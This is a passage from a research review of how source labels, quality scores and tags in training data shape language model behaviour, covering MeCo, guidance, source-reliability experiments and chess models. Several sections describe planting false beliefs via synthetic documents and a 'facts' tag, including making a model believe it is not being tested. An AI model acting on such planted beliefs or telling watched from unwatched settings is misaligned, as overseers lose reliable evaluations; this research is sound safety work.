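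Labels helped much less when the prompt already contained five solved examples. With an invented address for each test, MeCo's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, and that of a network trained without labels rose from 55.7 to 55.8. In the mixture formula, the examples may already have put most of the weight on quiz-like text, so adding a label would change little. Even the larger zero-shot gains could come from small shifts between nearly tied options.

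Some source labels may work without special training. Gao and colleagues cite 2024 work by Weller and colleagues in which phrases such as "according to Wikipedia" in the prompt improved performance. A Wikipedia address also made the standard network's text less toxic, although the effect was larger in MeCo.

### Quality scores and a failed replication

A training document can be labeled with its web address, which identifies its source, or with a rating of its quality, which might seem more useful for getting reliable answers. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (May 2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi compared the two, along with labels for topic and format. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter networks on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. A classifier had scored each document's educational value from 0 to 5.

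Of the labels tested, only the address sped up training. With five solved examples in the prompt, the network trained with addresses averaged 47.8 on nine tests, against 46.7 for standard training, and it passed the standard network's final score after only 60 billion tokens. The network trained with quality scores averaged 46.6, and the one trained with both labels averaged 46.1, which is worse than standard training.

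The authors then asked the same questions with a label that suited the test:

| Label used in training | Asked without it | Asked with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web address | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Topic and format | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| Quality score | 46.6 | 47.0 |

Of the labels here, "Quality Score: 5" is the closest to Byrnes's marker for highly reliable text. It raised the average score by only 0.4 points, and part of that gain just made up for a shortfall relative to the standard network. On CommonsenseQA, the label raised the score from 41.0 to 44.3, but the standard network scored 45.1 without any label.

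This is only weak evidence against Byrnes's idea. The collection contained only documents that scored 3 or more, so the label distinguished between three grades of fairly good text. A score of 5 also means that a page is educational, not that it is true. And these small networks may not have had much hidden knowledge to find, since they scored about 32% on MMLU, a broad exam on which guessing gives 25%.

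Fan and colleagues also tried and failed to reproduce MeCo. Their version averaged 46.7 with five examples, the same as standard training, and 46.2 without examples, half a point lower. They suggest that differences in the text, model or test software could be responsible. Their own method, which mixed in unlabelled documents throughout training instead of saving them for the end, did produce a gain. This gives some independent support for including addresses in training, but the evidence for MeCo's two-stage recipe is weaker.

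Six months later, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) partly reversed the result on quality scores. With unrounded scores, where a document might be labeled 37 instead of 4, the average rose to 47.3, while with rounded scores it stayed at 46.6. Open-ended descriptions of topic and format, written by a language model, also gave 47.3, compared with 46.7 for a fixed list of 576 combinations. The address still gave the highest average, 47.7.

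Fan and colleagues conclude that labels must make fine distinctions to speed up training. This is plausible because a label with three possible values can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of information about a document. But even labels that carried no information helped a little. Adding the same five new tokens to every document raised the average to 47.1. The network's attention to these tokens differed between good and bad documents, which suggests it had begun to sort the text by quality on its own.

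Adding fine-grained quality scores to addresses sped up early training, but the final result was about the same as with no labels. If each label carried useful information that the other lacked, using both should have worked better than using either alone. Three networks were trained for every setting that beat the baseline, which makes these gains of around one point somewhat more trustworthy than the results of Gao and colleagues' single runs.

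The two papers also give a reason to distrust training loss as a sign of learning. Loss fell faster in networks trained with full addresses, but the end of an address often summarizes the page, and the network can copy words from it. In a test that split the address, the domain alone gave 47.2 and the part after it gave 46.9.

### Why labels can hurt on short prompts

In the May experiments, the network trained with addresses beat the standard one by 1.1 points when the prompt included five solved examples, but by only 0.2 points without them. A month earlier, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) had reported a much more extreme version of this pattern in an artificial language.

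They generated sentences in five steps, each replacing every symbol with two or three new ones. At every step there were two possible sets of replacement rules, which makes 2⁵ = 32 different grammars. A label could reveal which rules had been chosen at none, one, three or all five of the steps. Half of the training sentences carried the label, and the other half had blanks in its place. The authors then gave the networks the beginning of a sentence without a label and measured how often they completed it grammatically:

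| Steps revealed by the label in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Three-step labels were disastrous with five symbols and helpful with ten. Full labels never clearly beat having none.

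Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the mixture formula. To answer without a label, a network has to infer the source from the prompt and predict what that source would write. Labelled training makes the prediction easier to learn because the label always identifies the source, but for the same reason it gives the network less practice at inferring the source.

The encyclopedia and forum from the earlier example illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a short question comes from the encyclopedia. A network trained without labels gives the encyclopedia a weight of 0.8. If its accuracy is 90% for the encyclopedia and 20% for the forum, it is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the time. A network trained with labels has learned the encyclopedia better and would be right 95% of the time if it gave the encyclopedia full weight. But without a label in the prompt, it gives the encyclopedia a weight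 of only 0.5, so it is right 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2, or about 58%, of the time. If a longer prompt raises both weights to 0.95, the network trained with labels does better, at about 91% compared with 87%. Adding the label to the prompt raises its accuracy to 95%.

The paper tested part of this explanation with probes designed to read the choice of rules from the networks' activations. On five-symbol prompts, the probes did no better than chance on networks trained with three-step or five-step labels, but they succeeded on the network trained without labels. On prompts of 50 to 100 symbols, this difference had mostly disappeared. On real text, Fan and colleagues found in November that probes could read a document's quality, topic and author more accurately from networks trained with labels. Those probes had up to 100 tokens of text, so the results need not conflict.

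One of Higuchi and colleagues' measurements is hard to reconcile with the explanation. Without a label, all the networks predicted the next symbol equally well, even early in the sentence. The loss at position 5 was 0.8867 with no labels in training and 0.8866 with full labels. A network that can't identify the grammar should predict worse at that point. A single wrong symbol makes a whole sentence ungrammatical, so tiny differences in probability could add up, but that seems a weak explanation for a fall from 81% to zero.

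The effect is also much milder in real text. Without solved examples, Fan and colleagues' network trained with addresses did no worse than the standard one, although the network trained with rounded quality scores scored 0.9 points lower. Someone who trains a network with labels should therefore include one in a short question, or at least provide enough text for the network to infer the kind of document.

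### Amplifying a label

If a label shifts the predictions in a good direction but not far enough, a user can exaggerate the shift. Fan and colleagues did this in their May paper with a technique called classifier-free guidance, which comes from image generation. The program runs the network twice on the same text, once with the label and once with an empty one, and gives each possible next token x a score of

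P(x | text, no label) · [P(x | text, label) / P(x | text, no label)]^γ

It then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The factor γ sets how strongly the label affects the prediction. At γ = 0 the label has no effect, at γ = 1 the result is the ordinary labelled prediction, and above 1 the program exaggerates whatever the label changed. In practice the program applies the same rule to logits, the network's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. It takes the labelled logit minus the unlabelled one, multiplies the difference by γ, and adds the result to the unlabelled logit.

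In the invented example from the start, the right answer has a probability of 41% without a label and 90% with the encyclopedia label. Guidance with γ = 1.5 raises this to about 97%, above the accuracy of the best source in the mixture. Guidance amplifies the label's effect without adding knowledge, so if the label makes a wrong answer more likely, guidance makes it more likely still.

Fan and colleagues tested this on 50 prompts about health and 50 about history. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the continuations from 1 to 10. For health, a topic and format label raised the average rating from 8.01 to 8.26, and guidance at γ = 1.5 raised it to 9.07. For history, the label alone made no clear difference (5.23 against 5.35), but guidance raised the average to 7.15.

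The results with the label "Quality Score: 5" were less convincing. In history, guidance raised the rating from 5.36 to 6.45. But the standard network reached 7.04 with the same label and guidance, even though it had never seen such a label in training. Its benefit can't have come from anything it learned about quality scores.

The ratings covered coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance together, and a model judge may reward text that sounds expert. The paper didn't measure whether guidance helps the networks answer more questions correctly. It argues that guided scores are no longer true probabilities, so multiple-choice tests can't be scored in the usual way, and that the networks were too weak to write out answers.

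Their examples include labels that don't suit the question. With a label for fashion blogs and γ = 2, the network wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". At γ = 4, it gave too much jewelry as the reason. Guidance amplifies what is typical of a source, so it improves accuracy only to the extent that the source is typically accurate. Researchers have also tried labels that refer directly to skill or correctness, which might avoid some of this problem.

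### Labels in larger models

Developers have started to use labels in much larger networks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a model with 196 billion parameters trained on 17.2 trillion tokens of text. Its training texts began with labels for their type, language, domain and source. The base model scored 31.6% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, higher than a DeepSeek base model three times its size. Because that score reflects every part of the training, it does not measure how much the labels contributed.

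Step 3.5 Flash also went through heavy post-training, and the smaller experiments provide little evidence about how that affects labels. Gao and colleagues didn't study the combination, and Fan and colleagues still listed it as an open question in November 2025.

Another difficulty is that anyone who can write in the prompt can influence which source the network infers. In an example from *Steerable by Design* (2026), a few Reddit-like sentences could be enough to make a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit write like Reddit. An address at the top of the prompt is also just text, so other text may outweigh it.

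The method proposed there moves the label out of the text. A separate encoder gives the network a signal about the kind of document, which the network can read but cannot change by writing tokens. The signals come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into separate features, so they can be far more specific than a source name. If a user sets the signal, the network no longer has to infer the source from the prompt. Otherwise, the model predicts the signal from the text, so the author of the prompt can influence it again.

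## Learning which sources to believe

The biographies didn't contradict each other, so the model never needed their token to decide which source to believe. A model trained on both medical textbooks and forums has a harder problem, because the two contradict each other. The model could compare each source with the rest of its training data and favour the one that fits better. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model does this without being told to.

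### A reliable tag and an unreliable one

The experiment started with the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open base model, and a list of 4,000 famous people. Each person had six questions, covering gender, occupation, nationality, region, birth date and death date. Invented aliases then replaced most of the names, so a training document might contain a question about what "xyz" did, with the answer "Queen".

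Other documents, called definitions, link an alias to a name. Each consists of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag represents the source and is a random string of six characters, so the model can't know anything about it in advance.

In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on questions and answers about the same aliases. For 1,000 people, the definitions had the reliable tag and gave a name that matched the answers. For another 1,000, they had the unreliable tag and gave a name that didn't match. For example, an alias might be defined as Socrates while the answers place the person in the UK. Definitions and questions were always in separate documents, so the model had to connect them across its training data.

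In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions, which gave new aliases for new people. This time all the definitions were correct. The reliable tag, the unreliable tag and a tag the model had never seen each appeared on 320 of them. The researchers then asked about the new aliases, with no tag in the question.

The model gave more correct answers about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag than about aliases whose definitions had the unreliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because it came from ordinary training rather than from an algorithm designed to produce it.

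Nothing in the second stage rewards this behaviour. It contains no questions, so the model can't lower its loss by relying on one tag's definitions more than the other's. Its loss on the definitions was almost the same for both tags, but it relied more on one tag's definitions when it answered questions.

The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with fresh tags and aliases. It first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters, probably because the task depends on facts about the people. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that the definition conflicts with the answers. When the researchers replaced the people with numbers, a much smaller network trained from scratch also showed the effect, though weakly. They also reproduced it in an image classifier.

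### Trust in one tag or distrust of the other

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also asked directly for the name behind each alias. The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was wider on this test, but the brand-new tag did better than the reliable one. The researchers say they are unsure why. The reliable tag beat the new one when they merged the two stages into a single round of training.

If a source with no track record does as well as a reliable one, the model may mainly have learned to discount the unreliable source. That would still be useful, but it gives no reason to expect much from a special token that marks only the best articles as trustworthy.

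In another experiment, the researchers varied how consistently the reliable tag marked true definitions and the unreliable tag marked false ones. When the reliable tag was right only half the time, the choice of tag made no difference. When it was right 95% of the time, *false* definitions with the reliable tag influenced the model's answers more than *true* definitions with the unreliable tag. The source's general record outweighed the questions and answers the model had seen that contradicted those false definitions.

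"Reliable" in these experiments means consistent with the other training documents. Consistent documents are usually true, but not always. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a widespread conspiracy theory could make its sources seem reliable in the same way. If a model were trained mostly on text by believers, the believers' websites would predict the rest of the data well.

### How a tag could change learning

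One explanation looks at how a training step on one document affects another. For a small step of plain gradient descent on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by about

ΔL(question) ≈ −η g(definition) · g(question)

Here η is the size of the step and g is the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss on that text rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also makes the right answer more likely. If they are at right angles, the model can learn to recite the definition with almost no effect on its answers.

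Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients in a model after only the first stage of training. For second-stage definitions, which the model had not yet trained on, the gradients aligned better with those of the matching questions when the definition had the reliable tag. This supports the explanation but doesn't show why the first stage aligns the gradients. The researchers suspected a known side effect of training on small batches of documents. Larger batches weakened the tag's effect, but they also made the model worse at everything else, so the test was inconclusive.

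The model might also store each definition with its tag and check the tag when someone asks a question. Probes trained on the model's activations during a question couldn't predict which tag the alias's definition had carried, which makes such a lookup less likely.

If the tag works during training, it differs from Byrnes's token, which he wanted to include in the question to retrieve stored knowledge. In these experiments the tag affected how much of a claim the model learned, and the user didn't use it afterwards. A claim the model barely learned may be hard to recover with any prompt.

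The effect is also fragile, appearing mostly when the person's name came last in the definition. This may be because the test questions went from alias to person, and models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". All of these results come from toy data, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues list as a limitation, along with the lack of a conclusive explanation.

### Two news sources that contradict each other

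In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of documents) the largest GPT-3 base model on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Some descriptions began with the name of a news source, either "TechNews" or "BusinessNews", and the two sources disagreed about what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one of the two and were the model's only evidence about which source to believe.

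The researchers then asked what the other 20 chatbots do. The table shows how often the model gave the TechNews answer:

| How often the unsourced descriptions agreed with TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right three quarters of the time, the model gave TechNews's answer 92% of the time. This may overstate its trust in TechNews, because if the program always picked the most probable answer, a probability of 75% would have been enough to produce TechNews's answer every time. The 60% in the last row could be chance, since five runs with 20 chatbots make only 100 answers. The name "TechNews" could also have already sounded more authoritative about chatbots, a problem that using random strings as source names avoids.

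Berglund and colleagues got much cleaner results than Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but their test was easier because the model only had to recall a description. In their other experiments, even the smallest models learned to recall what a chatbot does, while the largest GPT-3 acted as the chatbot only 17% of the time after training on paraphrased descriptions alone. Berglund and colleagues also tried a version of the test in which the model had to act on the more reliable source's description, but the early results were inconclusive.

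The experiment also had only one stage, so it doesn't show whether the model stored both descriptions and picked one when asked, or absorbed the BusinessNews version less during training. The difference matters for elicitation because the rejected claim is still there to extract only in the first case.

### Credible names in ordinary documents

Both experiments identified the source with a short label in a fixed position. Real documents show their credibility less neatly, through the people they quote, the institutions they name and their writing style. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied whether such signs affect how firmly a model adopts a false claim.

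The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one language model writes tens of thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, and another model is trained on them. One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained an already post-trained version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, usually on 40,000 documents per claim. To measure the depth of belief, they checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true statements.

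They then had a model revise the documents in four ways. One version attributed the claims to real, well-known people and institutions, another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed every affiliation. These three produced about the same level of belief. The fourth replaced technical language with layman's terms, which lowered belief on some tests. That revision also made the documents more generic, so the researchers couldn't tell which change lowered belief.

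Other properties of the documents mattered more. In a separate test that started with poor documents, belief rose substantially when a model rewrote them to state the claim directly and agree with one another on the details. Making them look more realistic helped much less.

This seems to contradict the experiments with tags, and Slocum and colleagues present it as a test of the same idea. But their setup was unlikely to show an effect of credibility. Each model saw only one version of the documents, so its training data never set a respected source against a dubious one. Nothing in that data showed that documents naming famous institutions were right more often than others. And when 40,000 documents repeat a claim, the model may accept it whoever makes it. A fairer comparison would put both kinds of document into one training set and have them disagree.

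The study gives reason to doubt that a model will automatically discount a false claim because its source looks weak. Consistent repetition was enough to overcome the source's apparent weakness.

### Knowing which source is better and acting on it

Ordinary training seems to leave models with a ranking of real sources. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed screenshots of news articles to a model that reads images, changing only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. The log-odds of "Yes" over "No" (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) ranged from +6.32 for the *New York Times* to −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*. If those are the only possible answers, the probability of "Yes" falls from 99.8% to about 1%.

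The ranking matched professional ratings closely, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but eight newspapers are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The model also rated the *Daily Mail* much too highly. Across seven models, larger ones tended to make bigger distinctions between newspapers and to order them more as people do. People write a great deal about which newspapers to trust, and a model can learn the ranking from that, so these results don't show that the models worked out reliability by checking claims against other text, as in the experiments with tags.

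The newspaper's name also had about 1.8 times the effect of the article's quality. Liao and Cao treat this as a reliability failure, but their question was about the source, so giving the source more weight than a single article is not obviously a mistake.

A better test is whether a model uses its ranking when it answers questions about something else. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, put documents from good and bad sources into the prompt, each labelled with a web address, and told the models to ignore untrustworthy ones. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so the models couldn't already know the answers. In the first of three tasks, only a bad source contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. In the second, a good source and a bad one gave different answers. In the third, the model had to write a summary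 without using anything from the bad source.

The table gives error rates where the bad source was written in the style of 4chan and the good one, if there was one, in the style of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*:

| Model | Only the bad source has an answer | The sources conflict | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
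| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

When the sources conflicted, o3 and o4-mini, which are reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering, were almost always right. But when 4chan was the only source, they repeated its claims nearly every time. To choose between two sources, a model only has to judge which is more reliable, but to refuse to answer, it has to judge a source too unreliable to use at all. The two training experiments also measured relative preferences, so they don't show that a model will reject a bad source when it has nothing better.

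All the models could identify the better sources when asked separately. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source and should be used with caution. It then drafted a vague mention of grant programs that only the fan fiction had described, and its final summary referred to one of them by its fictional name. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but size alone didn't help much within a model family.

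Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the cause lies in pretraining, the first stage of training, where models process text from every kind of source without metadata and seldom get two documents on the same subject together. They propose adding source labels at that stage. Using web addresses as labels has produced modest gains on ordinary question-answering tests, but Ahdritz and Kleiman didn't test whether it also teaches a model to disregard a bad source.

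### A tag for facts, true or false

A more direct way to make a model act on a marker is to train it to do so. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, wanted a single model that would believe any statement placed inside a "facts" tag. Safety researchers sometimes need a model to hold a false belief during a test, such as that nobody is testing it. Synthetic document fine-tuning can instill such beliefs, but it requires a separate training run for each set.

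Ordinary prompts are a poor way to make a model believe a claim. Slocum and colleagues had a model write 20 persuasive prompts for each false claim and used the best one. The prompted model applied the claim in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged.

Sutradhar and Roger therefore built a set of about 10,000 false statements and had language models write documents that treat each one as true. Each training example made from these documents began with a statement inside the tag, followed by one of its documents. The loss counted only the document's tokens, so the model learned to predict text that fits whatever is in the tag. The researchers also included some true statements so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood. They added ordinary instructions too, with an empty tag, an irrelevant one or none.

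They then put statements that the model had never seen into the tag and measured the belief rate, the share of responses that act on the statement without mentioning, even in the reasoning, that it came from the tag or the prompt. In one example, the tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and a user asked how old the company was. The model "remembered" the founding date in its reasoning, subtracted it from 2023 and answered 28 years.

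On simple questions, the belief rate for an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training statements and 0.86 with 10,000. Most of the rise came from the first 100 statements, and each tenfold increase after that added roughly 0.1.

Part of the rise reflects a change in whether the model cites the prompt. In a smaller test, the original model already acted on the tagged statement in 30% of responses, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8% of responses. After training, a 27-billion-parameter model acted on the statements about 90% of the time, but it usually said where they came from, which looks more like following an instruction than believing them. Its belief rate therefore stayed at or below 0.2.

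The beliefs were also weaker than those from a separate training run for each statement. The model abandoned them more often when a user asked if it was sure and then insisted that authoritative sources disagreed. Further training that rewarded the model for using a statement without citing it helped it resist this push-back, but it still resisted less well than models trained separately on each statement. This reward is almost the same as the belief rate, so a higher belief rate afterwards is weaker evidence of belief. A reading of the model's activations, which did not depend on what it wrote, found no sign that it treated the tagged statements as false.

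The held-out statements came from the same generator as the training statements, which may have made them easier. After 4,000 training statements, the belief rate was about 0.6 on false claims from two public datasets, compared with 0.76 on Sutradhar and Roger's own false claims.

The tag in this experiment determines what the model assumes. Training rewarded the model for predicting documents that agreed with the tag, not for checking statements against what it knew, so the tag works on false statements as well as true ones. The "reliable" tag of Krasheninnikov and colleagues likewise got its meaning from predicting agreement with the questions and answers. Calling a marker "facts" or "reliable" doesn't tie it any more closely to the truth. A developer who wants a marker for truth has to supply examples in which true answers differ from merely accepted ones, and has to know which is which.

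The facts tag also can't bring out knowledge that the user lacks, because the user has to write the statement. It might be more useful for questions with a premise, such as Byrnes's about solar cells in a world without AGI, because training with the tag pushes a model to work out what follows from the premise. But premises about AI may be the hardest. When Sutradhar and Roger used the tag for facts about the model's own situation, it did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary prompt.

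## Asking for text better than the training data

A network learns what a marker means from the texts marked with it. Byrnes wanted his token to stand for truth beyond what any human knows, which no text contains. Whether this can work is hard to test on scientific writing, because nobody can grade the answers. Chess is better for testing it, because players have numerical ratings, and programs called chess engines, which are far stronger than any human, can judge each move.

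### Playing better than the training games

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in game records from Lichess, a free chess site. One network was trained on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and the third up to 1,500. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the players' ratings, the board or the rules.

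When the program almost always picked the most probable next character, the first two networks both had ratings of about 1,500. A player with a 500-point advantage can expect to score about 95%, so the first network was far stronger than the people whose games it had learned from. The third network did not play better than the people it had learned from. Each rating comes from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, so the networks might do better or worse against people.

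The result depends on the temperature, τ, which controls how strongly the program favours probable options. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales them to add up to 1. At τ = 1 it samples from the network's own probabilities, and near zero it almost always picks the most likely option.

Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six worse moves, each 10% of the time. A network that has learned these frequencies is right 40% of the time at τ = 1. At a temperature near zero it is always right, because no single error is as common as the best move. But suppose instead that the other 60% of moves are all the same error. Lowering the temperature now makes the network worse:

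| Temperature | Accuracy when errors are spread over six moves | Accuracy when all errors are the same move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the players, though they prove that a single player who errs at random is enough. They also prove that sampling at τ = 1 can't beat the best source if every source is equally likely to answer any given question, because the network's average score is then the average of the sources' scores.

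Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6% in 100 games played by the network trained on the weakest players. The average gain in winning chances was only 2.15 percentage points per move, but in some positions it was more than 5. This fits the idea that weak players mostly lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

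Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because stronger players make less varied errors. A 1,000-rated player is something like a 1,500-rated player with random mistakes added, but the same isn't true of a 1,500-rated player compared with a 2,000-rated one. They found that moves became less varied as the rating limit rose. Another possible explanation is that a network of this size can only reach a rating of about 1,500 from bare game records. In another study, a network of the same size trained on games with an average rating of 1,690 also played below the level of its data.

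For elicitation, the table's second column matters more than the first. The popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA are errors that many people share, so a majority vote preserves them. Zhang and colleagues say their result shows only the removal of errors and gives no evidence that a network can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### Combining what different sources know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model can outperform the sources it imitates. They simulated experts who write short paragraphs about fictional people and places, then fine-tuned language models on the paragraphs. When the experts made independent errors, voting worked very well. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, GPT-2 answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

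A network can outperform the people it learned from without voting if they write mostly about what they know. Take a lawyer who is right 90% of the time about law and 30% about medicine, and a doctor with the opposite record. On a test that covers both subjects equally, each is right 60% of the time. If each writes half the text on each subject, a network that samples from their combined answers also gets 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text on law and the doctor 80% of the text on medicine, the network gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%.

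In the experiments, accuracy kept rising as the simulated experts stuck more closely to their own areas. With enough experts, it was nearly perfect, even when each knew only 1% of the facts. The question's subject acts as a context marker here because it makes the relevant expert the most likely author. The method fails on subjects where uninformed people write most of the text, which is where a source label would be most useful.

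Neither method produces a fact that no source knew. To test this, Abreu and colleagues asked two-step questions that required combining facts known to different experts. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another where that writer was born. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. The model correctly answered nearly all the single-fact questions but only 34% of the new two-step questions. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, got 20%.

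Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate fact first. Each step is then an ordinary question that some expert could have answered. The model therefore stored the parts of many answers that it couldn't put together all at once, and it needed space to write out the intermediate steps rather than a marker for quality. These chains of reasoning are still far shorter than those needed to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

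### A rating as a context marker

The networks in *Transcendence* had no marker for skill, but a network can estimate skill from the moves alone. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, also trained networks without ratings, using 16 million Lichess games. A linear probe on the activations of the larger network, which had 50 million parameters, distinguished players rated below 1,550 from those rated above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe on an untrained network reached 69.3%, so the moves themselves reveal some of the difference, but the trained network computes much more about skill.

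Karvonen then changed the estimate. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players, and added a multiple of the difference to the network's activations during play. The table shows the network's score against Stockfish's lowest level, which has a rating of about 1,300:

| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
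| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Games that open with random moves look like those of terrible players, and the probe classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. The network seems to have continued them as terrible players would. An intervention that in effect marked the players as strong recovered about half of the lost performance. The rest of the loss may come from the positions themselves, which are unlike any in the training games. Karvonen reports the best of several settings, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

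This clearly shows that the network could play better than it did. But when nothing in the prompt suggested a weak player, the same change added only 2.7 points. Karvonen attributes the small gain to the training games, which were already better on average than the network could play, so predicting an even stronger player left it little room to improve.

Another possibility is that a network asked to imitate a weak player doesn't compute the good move. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this on Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves and takes the players' ratings as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting and finds the best move at its highest. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating setting.

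They then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's activations into a choice of move. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves on new positions from 14.4% to 82.8%. A last layer trained only on activations from the highest band still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so the activations contain information about the best move in much the same form even when Maia-2 plays badly.

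Each retrained layer was specific to one concept and mostly did worse than the original on positions about other concepts, which counts against the idea that the retraining simply taught Maia-2 better chess. However, the target was always the move Maia-2 itself chose at its highest setting, so a user could get the same move by asking for a high rating. The experiment shows that Maia-2 keeps most of its knowledge when given a marker for weakness, but it gives no evidence of knowledge beyond what Maia-2 shows at its highest setting.

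Some newer networks let a user ask for more than any player has. The successor Maia-3 computes the marker for a rating k from two learned vectors, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes:

e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

A rating of 4,000, well beyond any human, gives γ = 0.2, which is a valid input. But training shapes the network's behaviour only at ratings that players actually have. At higher ratings, the network might play better, play the same, or break down. An earlier network uses the same formula for γ with a range of 500 to 3,000, according to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024).

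A rating written in ordinary text is weaker still. *ChessGPT* (2023) reports that stating a rating in the prompt only slightly changed the quality of that model's moves, perhaps because its training did too little to make it use ratings.

### Labels for correct code and good text

Unlike scientific writing, code can easily be tested to see whether it works. DeepMind trained AlphaCode, its 2022 system for programming contests, on both correct and incorrect solutions. A header above each problem gave its difficulty rating, topic tags, the programming language, and whether the solution was correct. When AlphaCode wrote its own solutions, the header always included "CORRECT SOLUTION".

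*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) measured what this added for a model with about a billion parameters. The system generated many candidate programs, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, and submitted up to ten of the rest. The table gives the share of problems solved:

| Candidates per problem | Before adding correctness | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
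| 1,000 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 13.7% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The same step also trained the model to predict whether a solution was correct, so the label may not account for all of the gain. The gain is large with few candidates and almost disappears with many. This is what we should expect if the label mainly makes good programs more common among the candidates, because with a million tries the filter will often find a good program without the label. If the label had let the model solve new kinds of problem, the gain would have remained even with many candidates.

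The rating tag described how hard the problem was, not how skilled the solution should be. The team got better results by choosing ratings and tags at random for each candidate, which made the programs more varied. A well-chosen tag could still help. On one problem with a neat mathematical solution, the model wrote 29 working programs with the tag "number theory" and 9 with "brute force".

"Correct" also meant only that a program passed the available tests. When the dataset had 12 tests per problem, 62% of the solutions the team checked by hand passed the tests but were wrong. After the team increased this to about 200 tests per problem, the share fell to 4%.

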